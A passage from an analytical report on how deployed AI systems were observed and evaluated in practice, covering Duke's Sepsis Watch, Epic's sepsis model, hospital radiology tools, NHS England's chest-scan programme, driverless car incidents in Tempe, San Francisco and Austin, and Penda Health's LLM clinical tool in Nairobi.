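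She was closer to the developers than Fussey was to the Metropolitan Police. Duke's team had asked for her help, and she co-wrote two papers with them, the 2020 paper on the launch and *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019). She later took a job at Google. Her judgement that Sepsis Watch succeeded therefore deserves less weight than her descriptions of how people used it.

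When nurses phoned doctors about the alerts, they reversed the usual chain of command, in which doctors direct nurses. They worked in different parts of the hospital and mostly didn't know each other. "Are you kidding me?" one nurse remembered thinking, according to Hao's *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* (reprinted in 2023). The head nurses held pizza parties to win over their colleagues. Before phoning, nurses read the patient's chart closely so they could defend the alert on medical grounds. They learned which times of day to avoid and how to tell whether a doctor was in a mood to hear about an algorithm.

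Duke's own researchers heard much the same when they interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors in early 2019. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, report that nurses opened calls with "how are you" partly to find out how busy the doctor was. They then mentioned a detail from the chart to show that this was not a cold call. Some doctors at first worried that a patient could sue them if they ignored an alert and the patient then developed sepsis. Others disliked the interruption. One described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow", and even less helpful when it contained no new information.

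Elish and Watkins call the nurses' effort "repair work". In their account, a new system breaks existing relationships and routines, and someone has to mend them before the system can work as intended. At Duke, nurses did most of this work, which hospitals tend to overlook and undervalue. They argue that people who value only the design of an AI system, which is typically elite and male work, will misunderstand why the system succeeded.

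The nurses' tact delayed some of their calls. Hao writes that they decided to discuss their high-risk patients in one call a day, when the doctors were least busy. The nurses whom Sandhu and colleagues interviewed described grouping patients by area of the department, which suggests that practice varied. Some also waited to phone until the chart had enough information for them to feel confident. The alerts gave the hospital a few hours' warning, and the nurses used some of that time to get a better reception from doctors, since a doctor who resents a call may not act on it. An auditor who compared the times of alerts and treatments could have found the delay, but might well have blamed it on laziness.

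Some alerts were correct but useless. An emergency doctor told Sandhu and colleagues that a call from Sepsis Watch came an hour after each of the doctor's orders for blood cultures. This is plausible because the designers had let the model use clinicians' actions as evidence, which made its predictions more accurate. A test on stored records would count such an alert as a success, even though the doctor already suspected an infection and learned nothing from the alert.

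Elish also found that staff had mistaken ideas about how the model worked. One nurse wrongly believed that it searched the records for keywords. A doctor advised colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than they were. Sandhu and colleagues' interviewees, by contrast, had admitted that they didn't understand the model. Mark Sendak, one of the project's leaders, told Wired that Elish's findings were more concerning than he had expected. His team changed its training and documentation after feedback from the nurses.

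### Did patients do better?

Duke's managers and clinicians thought their sepsis alert system worked. Hao reports that it "dramatically reduced" deaths from sepsis, but bases this on anecdotal evidence from the hospital.

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *2018 Impact Report* claims that compliance with the three-hour bundle doubled after Sepsis Watch launched. Sendak and colleagues found that in the months before the launch, 51% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics, a blood culture and a lactate test (a blood test for how badly the illness is affecting the body) within three hours, so compliance by their measure could not have doubled. The institute may have used a stricter definition or a different group of patients. A later review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, states that Sepsis Watch improved compliance, but the 62% figure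 it cites for prompt antibiotics also comes from before the launch.

Duke registered a clinical trial of Sepsis Watch. Veeva's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, a copy of the registration, lists 32,003 patients in a single group, with no control group treated at the same time. Wired reported that the trial finished in 2019, and Hao expected results in 2021, but no outcome results seem to have appeared. Even a good result would be hard to interpret, because researchers planned to compare patients before and after the launch, and the hospital was also training staff and sending them weekly compliance reports. Sendak and colleagues had considered assigning patients at random, but feared that doctors who knew the system would treat everyone differently. They suggested randomising whole hospitals later.

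According to Royer's (2020) summary of *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins also wondered whether the nurses' calls contributed to any improvement by keeping sepsis in the doctors' minds, regardless of what the app showed. One emergency doctor described imagining "the Sepsis Watch people upstairs" looking down, and thought this had made doctors more vigilant. If so, a nurse phoning with a simple checklist might have achieved much of the same effect. A trial could test this by having nurses in some hospitals call without the model.

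The trial's main measure was compliance with the bundle, which is a weak stand-in for survival. CIDRAP's *Study finds no link between CMS sepsis bundle, fewer deaths* describes a systematic review that found no evidence that compliance with the US government's sepsis bundle was linked to fewer deaths. That finding covers the whole bundle, which also includes fluids, repeated checks and other items, so early antibiotics may still save lives.

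The evidence is better for a different deep-learning model, studied in two other emergency departments. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, also a before-and-after study, reports that bundle compliance rose by five percentage points after the model was introduced and in-hospital sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 points. Patients received antibiotics sooner when nurses recorded telling a doctor about possible sepsis, which they did only about 55% of the time. This fits Elish and Watkins's view that the conversation between nurse and doctor matters a great deal.

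Other researchers have since tested the Sepsis Watch model on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at another health system, Summa Health. Such a test can show whether the predictions hold for different patients. Elish told Hao that the system had succeeded at Duke because the hospital's own clinicians developed it for one department, and doctors at a new hospital would have no such reason to trust it.

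### Epic's model, checked on records alone

Most American hospitals can't build their own system, and hundreds use a sepsis model sold by Epic, the country's leading supplier of electronic health records. Hospitals commonly introduce such tools without checking them on their own patients. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the scores Epic's model had given to patients at their hospital with the records of who had developed sepsis, and found that the model performed poorly.

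An observer on the wards would have had little chance of discovering this. An observer can record nurses' complaints about false alarms, but a missed case produces no alert for anyone on the ward to see. The doctors at Duke noticed only a few such cases, including two patients whom one doctor remembered going to intensive care without a call. Unlike the police on a London street, a hospital has records of which patients turned out to have sepsis, and an analyst can count the misses in thousands of cases from these alone.

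Researchers usually summarise this kind of model by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of Epic's first model found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

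In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which it trains on each hospital's own data instead of using the same fixed formula everywhere. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested this version on 227,091 hospital stays at four large American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. This is a clear improvement on the first version, but the results still varied considerably between hospitals, and most of the earlier problems with false alerts remained.

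The reason is the same arithmetic as in face recognition. Among adults who came to Duke's emergency department in six months of 2018, 6.5% had sepsis. Suppose a model catches 80% of the patients with sepsis and wrongly flags 15% of the others, which would fit an AUC of about 0.9. Of every 1,000 patients, it would correctly flag 52 and wrongly flag about 140, so nearly three-quarters of its alerts would be false. Staff who see mostly false alerts will probably start ignoring them, as nurses had done with Duke's earlier system.

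The validation study recommends that hospitals test the model locally, plan how staff will handle false positives, and find ways to silence repeated alerts, but its data could not show what staff already did. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case at a Nevada hospital in which a sepsis flag appeared for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. The charge nurse told another nurse, Adam Hart, to take her to a room at once and start intravenous fluids. A validation study would score this flag the same way as one at Duke, where a flag led to a phone call and a doctor's decision rather than directly to a nurse's instruction.

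Timing is also difficult to judge from records. Epic's second model, like Duke's, uses the drugs and procedures a patient has had, so some of its correct alerts may reflect what the doctors already suspect. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* describes a study of a rival system, TREWS, which flagged thousands of cases before staff had identified them. This result is more useful than a high AUC because an early alert helps only if staff haven't already recognized the sepsis.

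### What radiologists did when the tool disagreed

Radiologists who use a scan-reading tool often have nobody to ask about it, whereas a doctor at Duke could question the nurse. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, did fieldwork in three departments of a large American hospital, where radiologists were looking for breast cancer, looking for lung cancer, or estimating bone age, a measure of how far a child's skeleton has developed.

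In all three departments, the tools often gave an answer that differed from the radiologist's first judgement, without explanation. The radiologist might have missed a tumour, or the software might have reacted to something harmless, and the output didn't help the radiologist tell which. The hospital had introduced the tools to support the doctors' judgement, but they often made the doctors less certain.

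Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly took their tool's results into account in their final decisions. They used what Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation practices", working out how the tool's answer related to their own knowledge. The nurses at Duke did something similar when they searched a patient's chart for reasons to believe an alert. The radiologists in the breast cancer and bone age departments did not do this extra work.

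Checking an unexplained answer takes time and may not settle anything, and a radiologist who has already formed a judgement can finish the case without it. The police officers in London had no such judgement to fall back on and tended to go along with the software. A rule that a human must make the final decision covers both groups, but it often didn't stop the London officers from deferring to the software, and under the same rule radiologists in two of these departments made little use of it.

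An audit would probably have missed the difference between the departments, because all three had the tools and a qualified doctor made the diagnosis in each. Even a log of how often doctors agreed with the software would be ambiguous, since a doctor who ignores the software will still agree with it in most easy cases.

Lebovitz and colleagues studied one hospital, and their fieldwork can't establish that the lung cancer radiologists made better diagnoses. Engaging with a tool can do harm if the tool is wrong. The Wired article on Duke mentions a study of software for classifying moles, in which experienced doctors sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis because of the software's recommendations. Radiologists who disregarded a mediocre tool may have served their patients well. To find out, someone would need to use records to compare the doctors' first judgement, the tool's answer, the final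 report and the patient's eventual diagnosis.

In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard says medicine is "stuck between distrust and dependence". He and the cardiologist Eric Topol want to avoid disagreements between AI and radiologists by giving them clearly separate tasks. Doctors would no longer have to weigh unexplained answers, but the cases handled by the software would lose a second opinion.

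### Chest scans in English hospitals

In England, the observers arrived before most hospitals had the tools. NHS England, which runs the public health service, started a £21 million programme in 2023 to introduce AI for chest X-rays and CT scans in 66 hospital trusts across 12 regional imaging networks. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, followed ten of the networks from March to September 2024, and looked closely at three of them and six of their trusts. The team, led from University College London, interviewed 51 people, read 166 documents and sat in on 57 activities, mostly governance meetings.

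The National Institute for Health and Care Research, a public funder, paid for the study but had no role in its design or publication. Nobody refused the researchers access to anything they asked to observe. One author sat on the programme's oversight committee, and another held shares in Optellum, which makes software for lung scans. Two networks declined to take part, one because it was having serious trouble introducing the software, so the study may understate the difficulties.

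NHS England expected hospitals to sign contracts by November 2023 and start using the tools a month later. The three networks the researchers studied closely all missed both dates.

| | Original plan | Earliest to sign | Next to sign | Last to sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract signed | November 2023 | March 2024 | May 2024 | September 2024 |
| In use with patients | From December 2023 | September–December 2024 | July–December 2024 | January 2025 |

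Twenty-four of the 66 trusts were using the tools by November 2024, and 43 were by June 2025. The other 23 still had no working system more than a year and a half after the contracts were due.

Anyone with the contracts could have worked out how long the delays were, but the reasons came from the interviews and meetings. Networks received between four and nine bids each, and some members of the selection panels didn't feel they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. Suppliers had sent so much technical material that panel members could easily miss something important. Losing companies asked for explanations, alleged bias or threatened legal challenges, which many health service staff had never dealt with before. Only two of the 16 bidders won any of the contracts that the researchers studied.

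Networks could choose a tool but could not sign contracts for their trusts. Each trust had its own computer systems and its own safety and data protection forms, and many would not or could not accept a form designed elsewhere, so staff had to repeat much of the same work at each hospital. Some approvals waited for committees that seldom met. In one trust, a safety officer sped up the process by joining an extended project meeting and going through the hazards there.

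The programme was meant to relieve overworked staff, but it needed a great deal of their time. Radiologists, IT managers and procurement specialists had to fit selection panels, testing and training around their normal duties, partly during the busy winter months. Trusts with a dedicated project manager did better. Each network also had to supply performance figures before receiving funding, and seven had trouble producing them quickly because the data was held in separate systems.

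Suppliers trained a few "super users", who were then supposed to train their colleagues. They taught staff to read each scan first, then look at the AI's result, and give priority to their own interpretation. Some senior doctors wanted to know who would be responsible if the software and the doctor both missed a disease, but the training didn't cover this. One hospital couldn't restrict the tool to trained people because staff didn't have individual access settings, so it decided to keep a written list of who had done the training. It recognised that this would be much harder to manage in an emergency department.

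Four networks planned to tell patients through posters, leaflets or local and social media, and two had no plans to tell them. Ramsay and colleagues did not interview patients.

The English researchers saw the preparations, but the delays kept them from studying daily use or measuring any effect on patients and costs. So nobody in their study could report whether radiologists read the scan before looking at the AI's answer when they were busy, or whether they finished the report and paid the answer little attention, as most of the radiologists Lebovitz and colleagues watched did. The Nuffield Trust's *Using artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* describes a second phase of the evaluation as under way.

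## Driverless car pilots in Tempe, San Francisco and Austin

Some of the most useful evidence about driverless cars in three American cities came from people whom nobody had appointed to observe a pilot. Federal investigators reconstructed a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. Firefighters in San Francisco wrote reports about cars that got in their way, and a school district in Austin, Texas, found driverless cars in footage from its own buses. None of them needed a car company's approval to report what they found. But unlike the researchers in the English hospitals, who had set out to study the chest-scan programme, they came across the cars' failures in the course of other work, so they could say much less about how often the cars drove well.

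### Tempe: the last six seconds

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver behind the wheel to take over if it failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, spent 20 months on the case. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), draws on the car's sensor data, video, phone records, interviews and visits to the road at night.

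| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
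| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Finds a bicycle directly in the car's path and holds off braking for one second | Looks up at about this point |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't determine that she was moving across the road. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them.

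Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the safety driver time to take over. If the car still couldn't avoid a crash within its braking limit after that second, it would slow down gradually rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided the woman in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But a British research centre re-created the crash on a test track and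 also found that the car either stopped in time or slowed considerably. A technical test or a design review could have exposed all of these weaknesses before the crash, without an observer in the car.

The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap before the crash on the same stretch of road. At the speed limit of 45 mph, a car travels about half a kilometre in that time. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

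The safety driver told investigators that her phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log showed that she hadn't touched it. If investigators had relied on interviews, they might have blamed the tablet.

Video could mislead them too. In footage from the car's forward-facing cameras, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. Investigators who went to the road at the same time of night found that they could see much better than the video suggested. A police officer driving the car slowly towards a colleague standing in for the woman could see the colleague from nearly 200 metres away. The officer knew that someone would be there, so this distance overstates how early an unwarned driver would have noticed her, but the visit still corrected the false impression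 the footage gave.

### An empty passenger seat

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to make notes on what the software did. It then gave both jobs to the driver. The company said that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person and that the change let it run more cars. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a second pair of eyes and given the remaining person more to do.

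Uber had also removed the closest thing it had to an observer in the car when it had this driver start working alone in October 2017. It encouraged staff to report colleagues who broke the rules, and nobody ever reported her, but once she worked alone, her colleagues had little chance to see what she did.

A camera faced the driver's seat, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber said managers made spot-checks, usually after someone reported a possible violation, but it couldn't document how often. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at recordings of the driver in the Tempe crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, had a clean disciplinary record, and had earned a performance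 reward for the last quarter of 2017.

An auditor visiting Uber before the crash would have found a ban on phones, a three-week training course, a camera in every car and a disciplinary procedure. A good auditor would also have found that Uber's self-driving division had no safety plan or dedicated safety manager, and that it often ignored its own policy on drug tests. But finding out whether drivers watched the road required observing them at work. An outsider riding along might not have learned much either, because a driver with a stranger in the next seat would probably put the phone away. Unannounced checks of video from the in-car cameras would have been cheaper and more revealing.

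The NTSB studied one driver on one evening, so its report doesn't show how many others behaved the same way, but there is reason to think the problem was common. Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022) reports that Google had met it years earlier, when volunteers in its early test cars became distracted or tired even though the company had told them to pay attention. Waymo, which grew out of that project, concluded that a car that needed no human help would be safer. The NTSB also cites research from industrial monitoring and air traffic control which found that people are poor at supervising automation and get worse as failures become rarer. Uber trained its drivers on a closed course with motorised dummies as pedestrians, but a test there would miss this effect because drivers who know that a dummy may step out will look for it.

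*Work with AI and Work for AI* (Chu, Zong and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 26 safety drivers and describes them as front-line workers who had to cope with defective algorithms and bear risks created by others in the industry. Interviews are a good way to learn how drivers see their work, but they are less reliable for finding out whether drivers look at their phones, as the Tempe case showed.

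IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that investigators asked Arizona state bodies whether they had sought safety information from the companies testing there, and learned that the state had collected none. Developers could choose whether to send the federal government an assessment of their own safety. Sixteen had done so by late 2019, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. The NTSB wanted the government to make these assessments compulsory and to evaluate them, including how companies monitor their drivers' attention.

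Uber put a second person back in each car when it resumed testing in December 2018. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

### San Francisco: the fire department's log

Two companies in San Francisco later removed the safety driver: Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. With nobody in the driver's seat, other people on the street, including fire crews, were best placed to notice a problem.

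A report in the San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence* (2022) describes how a fire engine answering a call at about four in the morning on 5 April 2022 came up behind a garbage truck stopped in its lane. The crew would normally have driven around it, but a Cruise car with nobody at the wheel came the other way and stopped alongside the truck, blocking the rest of the road. The crew had to wait for the garbage truck's driver.

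There was no collision, so a count of crashes would not include this incident. Developers also count "disengagements", when a human takes over from the software, but this car had no human in it to take over. The car's own log might have recorded a cautious stop for an emergency vehicle. Only someone in the fire engine could see how badly placed the car was.

Reports like this one accumulated quickly in 2023. The local news site Mission Local obtained about 15, most of them from April, in which fire officials complained that such incidents had become a "daily occurrence". SFist's *SF fire chief fumes over self-driving robotaxis blocking first responders* (2023) gives a total of 39 for the year by late June. Mission Local (2023) counted some 55 in August and noted that the fire department had changed the reports' name in June from "Unusual Occurrence" to "Autonomous Vehicle Incident".

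Part of the increase may have come from crews writing more reports, as Mission Local acknowledged. City officials had been protesting to state regulators about the cars since at least January, which gave the fire department a reason to keep careful records. But the city's busiest engine answers roughly 9,100 calls a year, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), and a busy crew may not stop to fill in a form about a car that held it up for half a minute. The log therefore proves that the problem existed and shows some of the forms it took. Cars blocked fire station doors and routes to emergencies, drove into scenes where crews were working, and hit or nearly hit people and equipment. The log can't be used to work out how often a car stopped where it shouldn't have. Cruise and Waymo could probably have worked that out from their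 own data, but the city said they did not disclose it.

Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) reports that the companies described the city's protest letters as a standard part of the regulatory process. Waymo said it had "long appreciated a healthy dialogue" with officials. Cruise disputed at least one claim of interference, which followed a mass shooting in the Mission District in June 2023. In a video from the scene, someone shouts that a Cruise car is blocking emergency vehicles, and the car doesn't appear to move. Cruise insisted that the car had handled the situation properly, and SFist called the claim technically unproven. Settling it would have required the car's data and the fire crews' account of where they were trying to go.

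State regulators voted in August 2023 to let both companies carry paying passengers throughout the city at any hour. The Hustle's *Where there's smoke, there's an autonomous vehicle blocking a fire* notes that the police and fire departments had opposed the decision, citing dozens of incidents. About a week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck that was heading to an emergency, and a passenger went to hospital. *GM's Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off San Francisco's streets* (Hetzner, 2023) reports that the company immediately withdrew half its fleet. The crash had a faster effect than 55 written reports. A crash is easier to verify and harder to dismiss, but the reports had already described the cars and the fire department getting in each other's way.

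In September, Bay Area members of Congress Nancy Pelosi and Kevin Mullin asked the federal road safety regulator to collect more detailed data. Their letter cited the fire department's log and reports that the cars had obstructed public transport (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, *Bay Area lawmakers want Cruise and Waymo turn over safety data*, 2023). The fire crews had shown regulators what to ask about. General Motors has since stopped funding Cruise.

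### Why the cars stop

A fire crew can record that a car stopped, but usually lacks the time and equipment to study how that happened. Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction, and two colleagues studied this in *The Halting Problem*. They analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts had filmed while riding in self-driving cars, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023). They used public videos because, Brown said, companies treated their cars' actual performance on the road as a trade secret.

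In one video, a family of four stands at the kerb on a residential street. The car slows, and the two adults wave it on, but it stops beside them and waits 11 seconds. The family takes this as an invitation to cross, and the car moves off just as they start. They jump back onto the pavement, and the person in the back seat opens the window and shouts an apology.

The software had detected the family and stopped for them, so a test of pedestrian recognition would probably have counted this as a success. But it failed to interpret a wave, and then didn't account for the fact that people who have watched a car stand still for 11 seconds will expect it to stay there. Brown and his colleagues repeatedly found similar trouble when a car had to give way or work out whether someone was giving way to it. This may be because people do this without thinking and so don't describe it to the engineers.

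The study relies on videos that people chose to upload, and a strange encounter gets more attention than an uneventful drive. Enthusiasts may also leave out footage that makes a favourite car look bad, so the 70 videos can't show how often a car misreads a pedestrian. But other researchers can watch the same clips and disagree, which they can't do with an observer's memory of an afternoon in a police van. The team also knew something about how developers work. Brown writes in The Conversation's *Driverless cars* that it drew on experience of designing self-driving cars at Nissan.

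Brown and Hannah Pelikan, who studies how people interact with robots, have since done their own filming. Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) describes how Pelikan rode self-driving shuttle buses over a long period and recorded them from several angles. Brown filmed cars at American four-way junctions, where drivers have to work out among themselves who goes first. The self-driving cars were slow to decide, and sometimes they set off at the same moment as another car and both had to stop again. Pelikan argues that stopping isn't always safe, because other road users have to guess what a vehicle will do next when it halts without a visible reason.

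People in the street often make up for these mistakes. *Breaking ground* (Mlynar, 2025) uses Pelikan and colleagues' term "accommodation work" for how people fit a new technology into ordinary activities such as walking and driving. This resembles the "repair work" of the nurses at Duke. The family at the kerb did some accommodation work when they jumped out of the way, so there was no crash to count. A low crash rate may therefore reflect some skill by other people as well as good driving by the software.

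A journalist can also run a small test alone. In December 2024, Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post filmed Waymo cars at a marked crosswalk near his home in San Francisco. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that Fowler recorded more than a dozen driving past when he tried to cross. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo robotaxis always stop for pedestrians in crosswalks?*, the cars stopped for him about three times in ten, and he couldn't work out why they stopped only some of the time. Waymo didn't admit breaking any law but acknowledged an "opportunity for continued improvement". Fowler granted that many human drivers don't stop either, but he didn't count them at the same crosswalk, so his test doesn't show whether Waymo's cars were worse.

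### Austin: cameras on school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its lights flashing, and to stay stopped until it has finished. In 2016, Austin's school district put cameras on all its buses to catch drivers who broke this law. The cameras also recorded driverless cars, in the same way as any other car, in a situation where a mistake could kill a child.

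In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. The next month, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation in response to a media report of such an incident (Michigan Public, 2025). The case prompted Austin's school police to review their own footage, where they found violations by Waymo cars going back to the first week of term. The bus drivers were present, but they were also driving and looking after children. None had reported a violation, an assistant police chief says in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

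| Date | Event | Violations the district had counted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | Waymo assures the district that software updates are in place | 14 |
| 20 November 2025 | The district asks Waymo to stop driving during school travel hours | 19 |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall with NHTSA | 20 |
| 14 January 2026 | The district says that violations have continued | 24 |

Austin ISD, the school district, wrote to Waymo that five of the company's 19 school bus violations had happened after Waymo's assurance. In one of those five, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports that the district wanted the cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m.

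Waymo refused and instead announced a voluntary recall, saying it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, which stayed on the road because the recall was a software update that Waymo said it had finished installing on 17 November.

In December, Waymo also tested its software with the district's own buses (photograph in Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The district recorded another violation on 12 January. An arranged test with a parked bus and a prepared car can be useful, but it leaves out most of what happens on a weekday morning, including other traffic.

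The update didn't stop the violations in Austin, and the counts are too small to show whether it reduced them. By 20 November, Waymo's cars were averaging 1.5 violations a week. The district counted five more in the following eight weeks. If about three of those weeks were school holidays, the old rate would have produced seven or eight. Chance alone would produce a drop that large about a quarter of the time.

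### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

The NTSB began its own investigation on 23 January 2026. According to its preliminary account of the 12 January incident, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car, which had nobody in it, approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its software then sent a query to a remote assistant, a person Waymo employs or contracts to advise its cars from a distance, to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

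The software had stopped the car correctly, but a human assistant more than a thousand miles away gave it the wrong answer, and the car broke the law. The bus camera recorded the violation, and anyone watching would have blamed the software. To identify the assistant's error, investigators needed both the footage and information about the exchange between the car and the assistant. The NTSB hasn't yet determined a cause, and we can't infer from one incident how many of the others began with an assistant's mistake.

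The same footage showed five other vehicles passing the bus during that stop, including one that was following the Waymo car. Human drivers evidently break this law too, which is why the district had cameras. A fair comparison would need the number of times each kind of driver met a stopped school bus and how often they failed to wait. Waymo probably has the first number for its own cars. There was no collision or injury on 12 January, so crash statistics would not help with the comparison.

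An audit might have caught the assistant's mistake, but only if the auditors had compared a sample of assistants' answers with video of what was in front of the car. Checking that the assistants had completed their training would not have been enough. Outsiders know little about this part of the system. A contributor to Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society, who has spent four years pressing for changes to the industry's definitions of automation, admitted not knowing what a Waymo car does while it waits for help. This matters in San Francisco as well as Austin, because a car that waits in a lane of traffic may be blocking a fire engine.

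### What the regulator has published

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, roughly three-quarters of those the company owns, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo claimed to have completed the fix.

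Most of the incidents could come after the fix even if each car was making the mistake less often. The incidents before the fix came from about three months of the school year, and NHTSA may have been counting for much longer afterwards. Waymo may also have been driving more.

Waymo replied that it had received no citations involving school buses since March 2026. This is better evidence than its assurances of the previous November, because Austin's cameras would have kept recording its cars. It is still limited evidence, because a citation requires a camera or a police officer to catch the car, and the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

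The regulator could resolve much of this by publishing monthly incident counts alongside the distance Waymo's cars drove near schools. Its public filing refers only to "a large number of reported incidents", and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total is hidden.

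## Live trials of language models in clinics, software work and a shop

In Austin, outsiders could count some of Waymo's mistakes but not the times its cars had waited for a stopped bus. Trials of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, usually leave a fuller record because the software can log every exchange. But like the police logs, they seldom show why someone ignored a warning.

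### A button in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship and works without a doctor in the room. In February 2024, Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic patient records. When a clinician pressed a button, the tool sent the case details, without the patient's name, to an OpenAI model and returned the model's advice.

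Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) report in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use of the tool rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. Clinicians rated about a third of the answers, and 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs-up. Researchers from PATH, a global health non-profit, also observed work at a sample of the clinics and interviewed staff. They learned that clinicians often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. Any tool that waits for a request has this weakness, because a clinician who is confident and wrong won't ask for help.

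The notes also made the tool look worse than the ratings did. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of doctors checked 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had used the tool. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing in response. The doctors judged that 115 of the tool's answers (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation, and that clinicians had included 67 of these recommendations, fully or partly, in their final notes. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed as a result.

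Penda's quality team had earlier audited 100 randomly chosen cases and found no harmful answers. If 7.8% of answers were harmful, only about one in 3,000 random samples of 100 would contain none, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The two groups of reviewers may have used different standards, and the later panel looked only at the tool's longest type of answer, which had more room for a bad suggestion.

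### Warnings left in red

In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with a version that checked the notes automatically as the clinician moved through the record. A green tick meant no concerns, a yellow bell marked advice the clinician could ignore, and a red pop-up required the clinician to acknowledge it before continuing. The new version used GPT-4o, a model several generations behind OpenAI's current ones.

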